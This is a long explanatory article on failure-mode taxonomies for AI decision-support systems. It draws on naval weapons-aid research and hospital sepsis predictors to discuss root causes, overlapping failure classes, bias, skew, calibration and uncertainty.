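# Failure-mode taxonomies for AI decision-support systems

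## What is an AI decision-support system, and what counts as a failure?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, a ranking or a recommended action and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may soon deteriorate, and naval researchers are studying ones that would advise a crew on which threat to engage first. A failure-mode taxonomy classifies the ways the software and its user, working together, can go wrong. Engineers use one to look for weaknesses before a system enters service, and investigators use one to sort through possible explanations after an accident.

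*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, presents a taxonomy of how and why a weapons-engagement aid can fail. Its classes, in brief, are faulty recommendations, problems between operator and machine, and attacks by an adversary.

### Decision support and direct automation

Kroll and Berzins (2022) distinguish direct automation from decision support in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Their example of direct automation is an e-mail server, which delivers messages without anyone approving each one. Software that highlights part of a scan for a radiologist is decision support because it has no medical effect until the radiologist acts on it.

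Sepsis predictors will be a recurring medical example. Sepsis is common, dangerous and treatable, but doctors find it hard to recognise early. Developers have built several tools that estimate which intensive-care patients are about to develop it. These tools produce a warning, and a clinician decides whether to treat.

A military example is a ship that uses a laser to defend itself against a swarm of drones. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) summarises an NPS thesis in which Daniel Edwards trained an algorithm on simulated battles to choose whether to shoot the closest drone or the armed drone first. The algorithm is decision support if the crew receives its choice as advice, but the same algorithm is direct automation if its output controls the laser.

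US medical law draws a similar line. A 2016 act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on which software qualifies for this exclusion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists as one criterion that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The test depends on the software's intended purpose, not on how a tired clinician actually responds to an alert.

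Kroll and Berzins call it a gross oversimplification to assume that a person in the chain makes a system safer, because people sometimes confidently follow a system that is wrong and sometimes disregard an unexpected recommendation that is right. They ask instead whether the people involved can notice that the system has degraded and stop an unwanted effect in time. By that standard, a well-run e-mail service, whose operators watch delivery statistics and adjust the filters, may be under better human control than a diagnostic aid whose user sees only a highlighted patch.

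### From past records to a recommendation

Some decision-support systems use rules that experts wrote by hand. For example, a system that advises engine mechanics may follow fault trees from the maintenance manual. Most of the difficulties in this field come from machine learning, where an algorithm derives the system's behaviour from examples. The steps for a sepsis predictor are roughly as follows.

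1. Developers collect training data: records of past patients, with pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. Each record carries a label stating whether the patient had sepsis. Somebody assigned that label, and it can be wrong.
2. A training algorithm fits a model to the records. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The algorithm compares the formula's output with the label, measures the gap and adjusts the numbers to shrink it, over and over.
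3. Developers validate the model on records that they kept out of training. Kroll and Berzins warn that even this gives an optimistic estimate of the error to expect in use.
4. In service the model receives operating data, such as the readings of a patient whose diagnosis nobody yet knows.
5. The software turns the model's output into a recommendation. The model might give a score of 0.55, and if the developers set the alarm threshold at 0.6, no alert appears.
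6. A clinician decides what to do, with or without an alert.

No one in this sequence writes down what sepsis looks like. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify how a learned component should function. A wrong label is therefore an error in the specification. The specification is also always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that a case between two known cases should get an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms satisfy this smoothness assumption poorly.

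### Root cause, failure mode, hazard and consequence

In an invented case, clerks at a hospital code several hundred septic patients as having ordinary pneumonia. A model trained on these records gives similar patients low scores for sepsis risk. One such patient arrives, no warning appears, the staff do not start treatment, and the patient dies.

The mislabelled records are the root cause, the condition in design, data or operation whose correction would have prevented the failure. One can test this by retraining the model on corrected labels and running the dead patient's readings through it again. If it still gives no warning, the root cause lies elsewhere. The missed warning is the failure mode, the observable way the system failed to do its job. The patient's lack of treatment is the hazard, a state that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, and the patient's death is the consequence.

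Hazard is the hardest of these terms to define. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, covers any "real or potential condition that could lead to" a mishap. By that definition, the mislabelled records are themselves a hazard, and there is no distinction between cause and hazard. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the definition of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions outside the system. This narrower definition is more useful here because it identifies states that designers can try to rule out. A hospital cannot guarantee that every record is correct, but it can require a nurse to examine every feverish patient every four hours, whether or not there is an alert.

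Dependability engineers, who study how systems earn justified trust, divide the chain slightly differently. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out their vocabulary, in which a fault is the cause of a failure, an error is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. In the sepsis case, the bad labels are the fault, the badly fitted numbers are the error, and the missing alert is the failure. Separating errors from failures is useful because an error can exist for months before any patient triggers it, and somebody may find it in that time.

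Whether something counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a nurse notices the patient's confusion and calls a doctor, the software has failed but the ward as a whole has not. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. A sepsis tool that goes blank and shows a fault message is closer to a safe failure than one that displays a low score for a septic patient.

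Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that investigators who look for a chain of events tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors and overlook the organisation around them. Such an investigation could miss why the clerks miscoded the records and why nobody audited a sample. Bloomfield and Rushby add that many failures of complex systems arise from interactions among parts that all meet their requirements, so there may be no faulty part to find. The four terms still mark useful distinctions, but they don't give a complete account of an accident.

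### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

A patient's outcome doesn't by itself show whether a decision-support tool failed. A patient may die even though the tool's sepsis alert came hours early and the doctor started the right treatment at once. Another may recover because an observant nurse noticed sepsis that the tool missed.

Edwards's drone simulations show how poorly the outcome of a battle can reflect the quality of the advice. Johnson reports that the ship won 100 of 112 battles when it shot at the armed drone first, and 106 of 161 when it shot at the closest drone first. If the two sets of battles were comparable, shooting at the armed drone first was the better general advice. A crew that followed it would still have lost about one battle in nine, while a crew that followed the worse advice would have won about two in three.

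Edwards also tested three kinds of model on forecasting whether the ship would win, each on 69 engagements. Together, the models got 29 of 207 forecasts wrong. In 20 of those 29, the model predicted a loss and the ship won. A reviewer who examined only defeats would have found the other nine errors and missed these 20. The sample is small and comes from simulation, so it is weak evidence of how often a fielded system would err, but it does show that counting bad outcomes is a poor way to count failures.

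A recommendation should be judged by whether it was the one the system should have given on the evidence available at the time. This can be hard to decide for a learned system. Kroll and Berzins ask what an engineer is supposed to verify against when no explicit specification exists. In practice, a developer might promise a rate, such as catching 85 of every 100 cases of sepsis. A miss among the other 15 is a failure for that patient, but it doesn't break the promise. Kroll and Berzins point out that engineers cannot repair such a system one case at a time, as they might repair ordinary software, and so must judge it in the aggregate. A taxonomy, which sorts individual bad recommendations by kind, complements that judgement but cannot replace it.

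Dobbe, drawing on Leveson, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A tool that misses one case in a hundred can do great harm on a ward where the staff have stopped checking for themselves. A tool that misses ten in a hundred may harm nobody if nurses examine every patient anyway.

### The lifecycle, before and after deployment

Causes enter at different points in a system's life, and the stage at which a cause entered usually determines who can correct it.

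| Stage | What happens with a sepsis predictor | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Hospital and developer agree which patients it covers and how early it must warn | Before |
| Data collection | Developers gather and label past records | Before |
| Training | An algorithm fits the model | Before |
| Testing | Evaluators measure errors on unseen records | Before |
| Operation | Clinicians receive alerts and act on them or not | After |
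| Updating | Developers retrain the model or move the alarm threshold | After |
| Retirement | The hospital withdraws the tool | After |

Johnson and colleagues sort their root causes by whether they arise before or after deployment. The earlier causes include incomplete data, mislabelled records and poor validation. The later ones are errors in operating data, operator mistakes and hostile interference.

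The division is useful but imprecise. A cause can enter years before anyone sees its effect, as with the pneumonia codes. Overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples closely and then does badly on new ones, happens during training, yet Johnson and colleagues group it with the causes that follow deployment, presumably because its effects appear then. Updating a system also blurs the division, because a condition that arose in operation can become a defect in the training data. Kroll and Berzins describe a system for engine maintenance whose recommendations technicians follow and record. Developers then build the next version from those records, which show the recommended work preceding successful repairs. The system therefore keeps recommending that work, even if less frequent maintenance would have been as effective.

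### Why reading the code reveals little

Engineers normally gain much of their confidence in critical software by examining the program. For example, a doctor can read a hand-written rule that raises an alert if a patient's lactate is high and blood pressure is low, and object to it. A tester can also apply modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for this rule: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false.

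A neural network's code contains instructions to multiply and add, which are the same whether the network learned from clean records or from the miscoded ones. Only the fitted numbers differ, and typically no single number stands for sepsis or pneumonia. A reviewer can still find a temperature in the wrong units or a misplaced threshold by inspection, and some learned models are simple enough to read. Kroll and Berzins describe a project on pneumonia admissions in which a rule-based model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, which medical experts recognised as wrong. The neural network in that project was more accurate, but it had no such rule for experts to read.

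Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade safety-significant weapons software by its autonomy and the severity of the harm it could cause. The most critical grade requires analysis of the code, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) or an equivalent. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) judge that a learned function could probably not complete that analysis, which would leave a gap in certification. They propose reducing the function's autonomy or the severity of the possible mishap. Engineers must still grade purely advisory software under the standard, because any safety-critical information it supplies can contribute to a catastrophe.

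Kroll and Berzins cite work in which solvers proved mathematically that certain properties of a small neural network for aircraft collision avoidance hold for all possible inputs. Such methods scale poorly, so verification of large networks relies on testing, as the National Academies acknowledge.

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate how much testing can show with and without knowledge of a system's design. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about even. If they have also examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, the same test makes a further 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Without that examination, it would take around 115,000 years of testing to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the level that airliners require. A hospital tool may have a much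 less demanding target, perhaps one failure in a thousand uses, which testing can in principle demonstrate. Even then, the testers must draw cases at random from the conditions of actual use and know the right answer to each. For a sepsis predictor, those answers come from patient records, the same source as the mislabelled training data.

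## Which classes of failure does the basic taxonomy separate?

The Naval Postgraduate School's taxonomy has three classes of failure: the system gives a faulty recommendation, the operator and the system work badly together, or an adversary attacks the system. Nagy and Miller (2021) set it out in full in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, listing twelve failure modes under these classes and, separately, 31 root causes. They wrote for the officials who certify naval weapons as safe. Nagy is a research engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center's Weapons Division, and Miller is a retired naval officer on the school's faculty.

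### Why weapon certifiers needed it

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) certifies the Navy's weapons under MIL-STD-882E. For each function of a weapon, such as storage, launch, navigation or target identification, its evaluators estimate how likely the function is to fail and what would happen if it did. If the risk is significant, they can designate the function critical, which triggers a code check that is impractical for learned functions.

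Evaluators can skip the code check for a function that a person can monitor or override, because it counts as less critical. Certification therefore gives engineers a reason to turn an automatic function into decision support. But Nagy and Miller call a user's final approval meaningless if the user lacks confidence in how the algorithm handles problems such as gaps in its data.

The taxonomy gives evaluators questions to ask that they can't answer by reading the code. In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, a learned function has to distinguish a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower, and it is right about nine times in ten. An evaluator could ask one question for each of the three classes: whether the training images included enough steeples, whether crews tend to accept whatever the software marks as a launcher, and whether an outsider could have altered the images.

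Nagy's division sponsored the research behind the taxonomy, a one-year project that began in October 2020. According to Johnson and colleagues, Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the school, developed the taxonomy, while student teams studied decision risk, trust, air and missile defence, and data management. The researchers reviewed the literature, talked to experts and worked through combat scenarios. In describing their method, they don't mention using failure records from systems in service, so readers can use the taxonomy to decide where to look for failures but not to judge which ones are common. Nagy and Miller also label both of their lists as examples, so they don't claim the lists are complete.

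### The twelve failure modes

| Class | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Faulty recommendation | Biased recommendation; skewed recommendation; uncertain recommendation |
| Human–machine operation issues | Operators trust the system too little; operators trust it too much; operators ignore it; operators misunderstand its recommendations; operators introduce errors into it |
| System under attack | An adversary takes control of the system; corrupts the system and its outcomes; jams it or shuts it down; gains access to its information |

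Nagy and Miller don't define the three kinds of faulty recommendation. On a natural reading, a recommendation is biased if its errors systematically affect a particular group or kind of case, skewed if it favors an option more than the evidence warrants, and uncertain if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The sepsis tool that learned from miscoded pneumonia records gave biased recommendations, because the patients it missed resembled the miscoded ones.

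The modes in the human–machine class mix attitudes, such as distrust, with observable behaviour, such as ignoring the system. Either can occur without the other. A crew may distrust an aid but follow it because their orders say so, or trust it but miss its advice because four other alarms are sounding. Misunderstanding is distinct from both. For example, a doctor might read a sepsis score of 0.55 as a 55 per cent chance of sepsis when the developers never scaled it as a probability.

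Whether these modes cause harm depends on the quality of the advice. A wrong recommendation may do no damage if the crew rejects it. Many accidents with decision-support systems will therefore need at least two entries, one for the recommendation and one for the operator's response.

Operator errors particularly complicate the certifiers' workaround for the code check. Nagy and Miller describe an imaginary delivery robot whose user can change its data, its route and its threshold for success. These controls reduce the software's autonomy, but Nagy and Miller acknowledge that a user could also use them to enter something wrong. They expect proper training to deal with this, which is plausible for a routine task but less so for a crew under fire.

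The attack class includes failures that don't involve faulty recommendations. An adversary who shuts the system down leaves the crew with no advice. An adversary who only reads the system's information learns what the ship is likely to do, even if every recommendation is correct and the crew uses them all sensibly.

On their project poster, Johnson and colleagues show the same twelve modes and add three more to the human–machine class: the system identifies operator error, operator misuse, or operator fatigue or inattention. These look more like safeguards than failures. An accurate warning that the watch officer has stopped responding is useful. The software would fail if it raised that warning wrongly, or locked out an officer who was attending to something more urgent.

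### The 31 root causes

Nagy and Miller take their list of eight types of causes from a talk that Johnson gave in March 2021. The last column below follows Johnson and colleagues' division into causes before and after deployment, except that overfitting is grouped with the other faults of the learning algorithm.

| Type of cause | Examples | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biased data; incomplete data; corrupted data; mislabelled data; mis-associated data; no rare examples; unrepresentative data | Before |
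| Data validation | Poor collection methods; poor validation methods; improper validation criteria; too little validation | Before |
| Learning algorithm | Underfitting; overfitting; wrong cost function; wrong kind of algorithm or model | Before |
| Operating data | Uncertainty or error; corruption; types of data that the system was not designed to handle | After |
| Operational complexity | Events move too fast for operator and machine; there are too many options, or no viable one | After |
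| Operator trust | Lack of explainability; lack of confidence; overreliance; too little training or experience | After |
| Operator-induced error | "Inverse trust", in which the software treats the operator as unreliable; accidental or intentional misuse; an operator who fails to do their part through accident, overload, negligence or confusion | After |
| Adversarial attack | Hacking; deception; inserting false or corrupt data; gaining control of the system | After |

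Underfitting means the model has too high an error even on its own training examples. The cost function is the measure of error that the training algorithm is designed to reduce, so the wrong one trains the model for the wrong task. Explainability is how well a user can learn why the system made a recommendation. Nagy and Miller don't explain how mis-associated data differ from mislabelled data. Presumably the label or reading is correct but belongs to another record, as when a laboratory files one patient's results under another's name.

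Nagy and Miller illustrate mislabelled data with the example of a weapon that uses radar images to recognise a turning point on its route. The label gives the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres. The ground is about 3,400 feet higher than the label indicates, so the weapon is likely to fly into it.

The timing in the table is approximate for other causes as well as overfitting. A lack of explainability usually results from design decisions made before any operator sees the system. Sabotage can also occur before deployment, as in Nagy and Miller's example of an adversary who manipulates the training data. For these causes, "after" better describes when the problem becomes visible than when it starts.

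These causes may also not all be root causes, since several of them produce others on the same list. Poor collection methods lead to unrepresentative data, and weak validation lets mislabelled records through. In the sepsis case, correct coding would have prevented the patient's death, but so would an audit that caught the bad codes. One investigator might record the cause as mislabelled data and another as too little validation, and both would be right. A hospital that wants to count its failures by cause must first decide how far back its investigators should trace each one.

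### Where the taxonomy came from

Nagy and Miller credit their table of failure modes to José Faria's *Non-determinism and Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which he presented at a software reliability workshop in 2017. Their slides on the same work, *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, repeat the credit. Neither document quotes Faria or says whether the table is Faria's own or an adaptation.

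There are reasons to doubt that Faria wrote all twelve modes in this form. Johnson and colleagues list developing the taxonomy as Johnson's own part of the project, and their poster shows the same modes in the same words without mentioning Faria. Nine of the twelve modes also concern operators and intruders, whereas Faria's paper, judging by its title, is about machine learning. *Machine Learning Safety* (Faria, 2018) surveys what safety engineers should understand about supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for good actions. That background would be most relevant to the class of faulty recommendations. This evidence doesn't disprove the attribution to Faria, but the attribution needs checking against the 2017 paper before anyone repeats it.

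Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, is the other source on machine-learning safety that Nagy and Miller list, though they don't tie his work to any particular claim. His influence is easier to see in Johnson's 2022 talk, which divides AI applications into cyber-physical systems (such as self-driving cars), decision sciences, and data products (such as internet search). The subtitle of Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) names the same three areas. Johnson places warfare decision aids in the decision sciences, where software recommends plans and strategies.

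Johnson adds that each area has its own range of failure modes and needs its own safety measures. If so, a taxonomy designed for decision aids may not work for an autopilot. She also separates applications by the severity of their consequences. Safety matters most where a prediction can profoundly affect people's lives, and less where a mistake does little harm, as with a poor film recommendation. Varshney therefore seems to have helped define which systems the taxonomy is for, but there is no sign that the three classes of failure came from him.

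### Where the classes overlap

The classes describe different aspects of a failure, so a single event can belong to more than one. "Faulty recommendation" describes what the software produced, "human–machine operation issues" describes how people and software worked together, and "system under attack" describes who was responsible. An event would belong in all three if an adversary added false records to the training data of a shipboard aid, the aid then ranked one type of drone too low, and the crew followed its advice without looking at the radar.

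The taxonomy lists adversarial attack both as a class of failure and as a type of root cause. The failure is that an adversary controls the system, and the cause is that an adversary has gained control of it, so the cause doesn't explain the failure. An investigator would want to know how the adversary got in, perhaps through a stolen password or an unguarded maintenance port.

Overreliance also appears twice, as a failure mode in the human–machine class and as a cause under operator trust, so an investigator could report that the crew relied on the system too much because of overreliance. It is better to treat overreliance as a failure mode, since an observer can watch a crew accept bad advice. Possible causes elsewhere on the list include too little training and events that move too fast for the crew to check the advice.

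Corrupted data raise a different difficulty because the corruption may be accidental or hostile. Nagy and Miller describe a ship's maintenance team that has to load new training data into a weapon over a poor connection to shore. The download breaks off several times, the checksums that should reveal a damaged file are misplaced, and the crew believes it has a good copy. Although there was no attack, the weapon may now malfunction unpredictably. The list of causes covers this case because it includes corruption without specifying who was responsible, but the only entry for corruption in the list of modes attributes it to an adversary.

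Ganesh Pai, a safety engineer, noticed a similar confusion in Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which separates failures caused by an adversary from those inherent in a system's design. In *Failure Modes in ML* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, Pai observed that many of the listed modes seemed to belong to the software. Others belonged to the process of developing it, and so were potential causes of failures in the software. He asked whether it was common to combine the two. His question also applies to the Navy's taxonomy, where even the examples that Nagy and Miller give for their classes are partly causes. They give inherited bias in the training data as an example for faulty recommendations, and manipulated training data as an example for sabotage.

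The distinction matters because modes and causes don't correspond one to one. The matrix below shows some plausible links between four causes and four failure modes in a hypothetical aid that ranks approaching drones for the crew of a ship's laser. A dash means no direct link is obvious, though one is possible.

| Root cause | Biased recommendation | Uncertain recommendation | Operators trust the aid too much | Operators ignore the aid |
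|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training data | One type of drone always ranks too low | – | – | The crew has seen it make the same mistake repeatedly |
| No rare examples in the training data | Unusual drones rank too low | Unusual drones get nearly equal scores | – | – |
| Lack of explainability | – | – | The crew can't see that the grounds for the advice are weak | The crew sees no reason to believe surprising advice |
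| False data from an adversary | The adversary's own drones rank too low | Conflicting radar tracks leave the ranking open | – | False alarms have worn out the crew's patience |

Each row shows one cause with more than one possible result. False data can bias the ranking, leave it unsettled or lead the crew to ignore the aid. The columns are more useful to an investigator, who normally starts from the failure. If a crew has stopped using the aid, the remedy might be to correct the labels, show the reasons for each ranking or protect the radar feed. A captain who blamed the crew and ordered more training would fix none of these problems. The last column also shows that one failure mode can cause another, since mislabelled data put the crew off only by producing bad recommendations.

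Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, avoid some of these overlaps by ignoring who or what caused an output. They classify outputs by whether developers had expected the component's behavior and whether the output was accurate, and they count only outputs that can put the wider system into a hazardous state. In one of their examples, sensor errors can make lane markings seem farther away than they are to a car's lane-keeping software, and the car may then drift out of its lane. Deliberate interference with the input can cause the same kind of error, so they put both in the same category. An investigator could therefore describe the failure first, but would still need to establish its cause.

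Smith and colleagues' scheme also covers outputs that are accurate but dangerous, which the Navy's taxonomy does not. For example, collision-avoidance software for an unmanned aircraft might learn through rewards that banking left is a good way to avoid another aircraft. When two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so if the other pilot obeys and the software banks left, they may collide. Smith and colleagues call the action accurate because it is the best one by the measure used in training. If the software only advised a remote pilot, the Navy's taxonomy would have no obvious failure mode for its advice. The advice is neither biased towards a group of cases nor uncertain, and calling it skewed would stretch the term. The Navy's list of causes does include a wrong cost function, which fits well.

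A simple mistake is nearly as hard to place in the taxonomy. The wrong elevation in Nagy and Miller's navigation example is a single false value that needn't reflect systematic bias or uncertain evidence. The taxonomy also has no mode for a system that stops working by accident. It covers an enemy jamming the aid, but not a broken cooling fan that makes the screen go dark.

### The 2022 version

Johnson changed the list of failure modes in her 2022 talk, and some of the changes are relevant to these gaps. She lists the modes without grouping them into classes, so a reader no longer has to decide whether false data from an enemy belong under bad advice or under attack. She adds a general entry for wrong predictions, which would cover the false elevation, and another for a poor decision by a system in automated mode, which extends the list beyond decision support.

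Other changes are harder to explain. The 2022 list omits misunderstood recommendations, errors introduced by operators and an adversary's access to information, although these are no less likely than before. It also changes operators who "lack" trust to operators who "lose" it, which suggests a decline after bad experience and seems to leave out a crew that distrusted the system from the start. The entry for an adversary who corrupts outcomes now describes one who injects corrupt data. This is a step back, because the 2021 wording at least described the effect rather than the method.

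Removing the classes therefore avoids the sorting problem but does not separate modes from causes. Evaluators can also more easily overlook a whole area without the classes, which helped them remember that a weapon can fail through its crew or its enemies as well as its software.

Johnson's talk also includes a scheme from a student team that studied decision aids for air and missile defence. The team divides failures into four types: operational failures, programming failures in the AI, problems of human–machine interaction, and adversarial attacks. The operational type covers ordinary equipment trouble, such as a faulty sensor or launcher, and would include the broken fan. But the scheme keeps the older overlap. For example, it classes software identifying a hostile threat as non-hostile as a programming failure, and a recognition mistake caused by an enemy as an attack. In either case,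 the crew would see the same wrong label on the screen and could report it at once without knowing which type of failure it was.

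## How do biased, skewed and uncertain recommendations differ?

Nagy and Miller do not define biased, skewed or uncertain recommendations, and neither do the project's poster or Johnson's 2022 talk. In the talk, Johnson attributes uncertain predictions to uncertainties in the data, which gives a cause but not a definition. Nagy and Miller also combine bias and skew in their example of a faulty recommendation, which comes from training data with inherited biases that skew the results.

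Part of the confusion arises because "bias" means different things in different fields, as *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems* (Lai, Oliveira et al., 2020) points out. To a statistician, a measurement is biased if it is systematically too high or too low. In biometrics, which identifies people by features such as their faces, a system is biased if it performs systematically better for some demographic groups than for others.

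Under the working definitions given earlier, recommendations are "biased" if their errors fall more heavily on one group or kind of case, which is the biometric meaning of the word. They are "skewed" if they lean towards one option, which is close to the statistical meaning of "bias". They are "uncertain" if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, whether or not the system shows this to the user.

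Bias and skew are patterns across many cases. If a sepsis tool misses one elderly patient, an investigator needs other patients' records to tell whether the tool does worse with the elderly, raises too few alerts in general or made an isolated mistake. Uncertainty, by contrast, can be a property of a single case.

### Bias as a difference in error rates

The simplest way to measure bias is to compare the same error rate across groups. Lai and colleagues did this for face recognition at a security checkpoint, where software helps an officer decide whether travellers are who they claim to be. They used a database from the 1990s with 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Overall accuracy was 91.6 per cent, but the software failed to match 12.3 per cent of the women to their own identity, compared with 7.5 per cent of the men. The gap between age groups was wider, with failure rates of 2.1 per cent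 for people born in the 1930s and 18.8 per cent for those born in the 1980s.

Lai and colleagues attribute the gap between the sexes to the database being about 64 per cent male. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the software on equal numbers of men and women. The software made no errors for some groups, including people born in the 1920s, which may only mean that the database contained few people from those groups.

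An evaluator also has to choose which error to compare. A failed match inconveniences an honest traveller, while a false match lets an impostor through, so Lai and colleagues suggest giving a false match ten times the weight. In their worked example, for people born in the 1930s, they mistakenly apply the weight of ten to the failed matches and get a risk score of 0.209. Their formula gives 10 × 0.0012 + 1 × 0.0208, or about 0.033, so the score they report is about six times the correct one.

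### Skew as a lean towards one option

A system can be biased without being skewed overall, and vice versa. In the invented example below, two sepsis tools each assess 100 older and 100 younger patients, with 20 sepsis cases in each group.

| | Alerts for septic patients | Alerts for other patients | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, older patients | 12 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 12 |
| Tool A, younger patients | 20 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 28 |
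| Tool B, older patients | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 30 |
| Tool B, younger patients | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 30 |

Tool A raises 40 alerts when 40 patients have sepsis, so it is not skewed overall towards alerting or staying silent. But it is biased, because it misses 40 per cent of the older patients with sepsis and none of the younger ones. Tool B treats both age groups identically but is skewed towards alerting, because it raises 60 alerts when 40 patients have sepsis.

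Tool B may over-alert by design. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes, so a hospital might reasonably lower the alarm threshold and accept 20 unnecessary alerts. It is therefore better to check for skew in the tool's risk estimates, before anyone applies a threshold. If the average estimate is 30 per cent and only 20 per cent of the patients have sepsis, the estimates are skewed. If the average is right and the extra alerts come from the threshold, the hospital has chosen to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, and it can defend or change that choice.

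### Calibration

Risk estimates are calibrated if, at every level of probability, events happen about as often as estimated. For example, events given a probability of 80 per cent should happen about 80 per cent of the time.

| Patients | Estimated risk of sepsis | Patients who had sepsis | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 80% | 3 | 60% | 20 points |
| 6 to 10 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0 points |

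Each row contains half the patients, so the average gap is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0, or 10 percentage points. Engineers call this average the expected calibration error. The estimates are also skewed by 10 points, because they average 50 per cent and only 40 per cent of the patients had sepsis.

The two measures agree here but can differ. If two of the last five patients had had sepsis instead of one, the average estimate would have matched the overall rate of 50 per cent. The skew would be zero because the tool favoured neither answer, but the tool would still be overconfident, with its high estimates 20 points too high and its low estimates 20 points too low.

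Ten patients are far too few to judge a real tool. Even if each of the first five patients had a true sepsis risk of exactly 80 per cent, three or fewer would turn out to have sepsis about a quarter of the time.

A tool can also be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave all ten patients a risk of 40 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on this group but wouldn't help the doctor decide whom to treat. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each estimate and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), reflects both qualities, and a lower score is better. It is 0.22 for the original estimates and 0.24 for the uniform 40 per cent, so the miscalibrated tool does slightly better.

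Calibration can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose a tool gives every patient a sepsis risk of either 80 or 20 per cent, is perfectly calibrated, and raises an alert at 80. On one ward, 50 of 100 patients get the higher score. Of the 50 patients who have sepsis, the tool misses 10, or 20 per cent. On another ward, where sepsis is rarer, 10 of 100 patients get the higher score. Of the 26 patients who have sepsis, the tool misses 18, or 69 per cent.

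This tool is heavily biased against patients on the second ward if bias is measured by missed cases, but a given estimate means exactly the same thing on both wards. Lowering the threshold on the second ward could equalize the miss rates, but it would cause many more false alarms there. The hospital should specify which measure matters before anyone tests for bias, because whether the original tool has failed depends on what the hospital required of it.

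### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that would remain even with complete knowledge of how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, two patients may have identical readings, but only one may develop sepsis. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. The training records may contain few patients like the one being assessed, or a sensor may have failed.

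The naval researchers write mostly about missing knowledge. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists epistemic uncertainty first among ten factors that make a decision complex, and describes it as the amount of uncertainty in the knowledge of the situation. Nagy and Miller, in their list of root causes, use "epistemic" for uncertain or erroneous operating data. Both uses concern the information the crew and the software have about the battle. Neither covers gaps in what the model has learned, which can be large even if every radar works perfectly.

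A single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A model might put a patient's risk of sepsis at 50 per cent because 500 of 1,000 similar patients had it, or because one of only two similar patients did. The true rate probably lies between 47 and 53 per cent in the first case, but could be almost anything from 1 to 99 per cent in the second. More data would therefore improve the second estimate much more than the first.

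Collecting more examples with the same inputs can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Engineers sometimes call it irreducible, but that depends on which inputs the system receives. Two patients with the same pulse and temperature may have different blood results, so a tool that reads all three may be able to distinguish them. A crew facing aleatoric uncertainty can only prepare for more than one outcome, while a crew facing epistemic uncertainty may be able to check another sensor.

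An uncertain recommendation may not be a failure at all. If the evidence leaves a patient's risk at 50 per cent, a tool that displays 50 per cent is working correctly. It fails if it displays a firm answer instead, or if the developers could easily have collected the missing evidence. A tool whose estimates are nearly always close to 50 per cent may also fail its users, even if those estimates reflect the evidence, because users need help choosing.

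Johnson suggests that decision aids should have metacognition, meaning that they monitor their own uncertainty, alert the operator to it and, if necessary, hand over to manual operation. This would require, among other abilities, evaluating uncertainty in the system's knowledge separately from uncertainty in its outputs, and recognising unfamiliar situations. In her talk she presents this as a proposal, without test results. Metacognition would be most valuable for epistemic uncertainty, since a model can produce a confident answer in situations it has never encountered.

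### The drone-defence forecasts

Simulated battles between a ship and a drone swarm show how these modes appear in test results. Edwards (2021), in *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms*, ran 273 of these battles in a wargame built at the Naval Postgraduate School. Some swarms had only one type of drone, and others mixed bombers, fighters and reconnaissance drones. The ship used either the closest-first or the armed-first tactic. Under armed-first, its laser ignored fighters and reconnaissance drones because they could not damage the ship.

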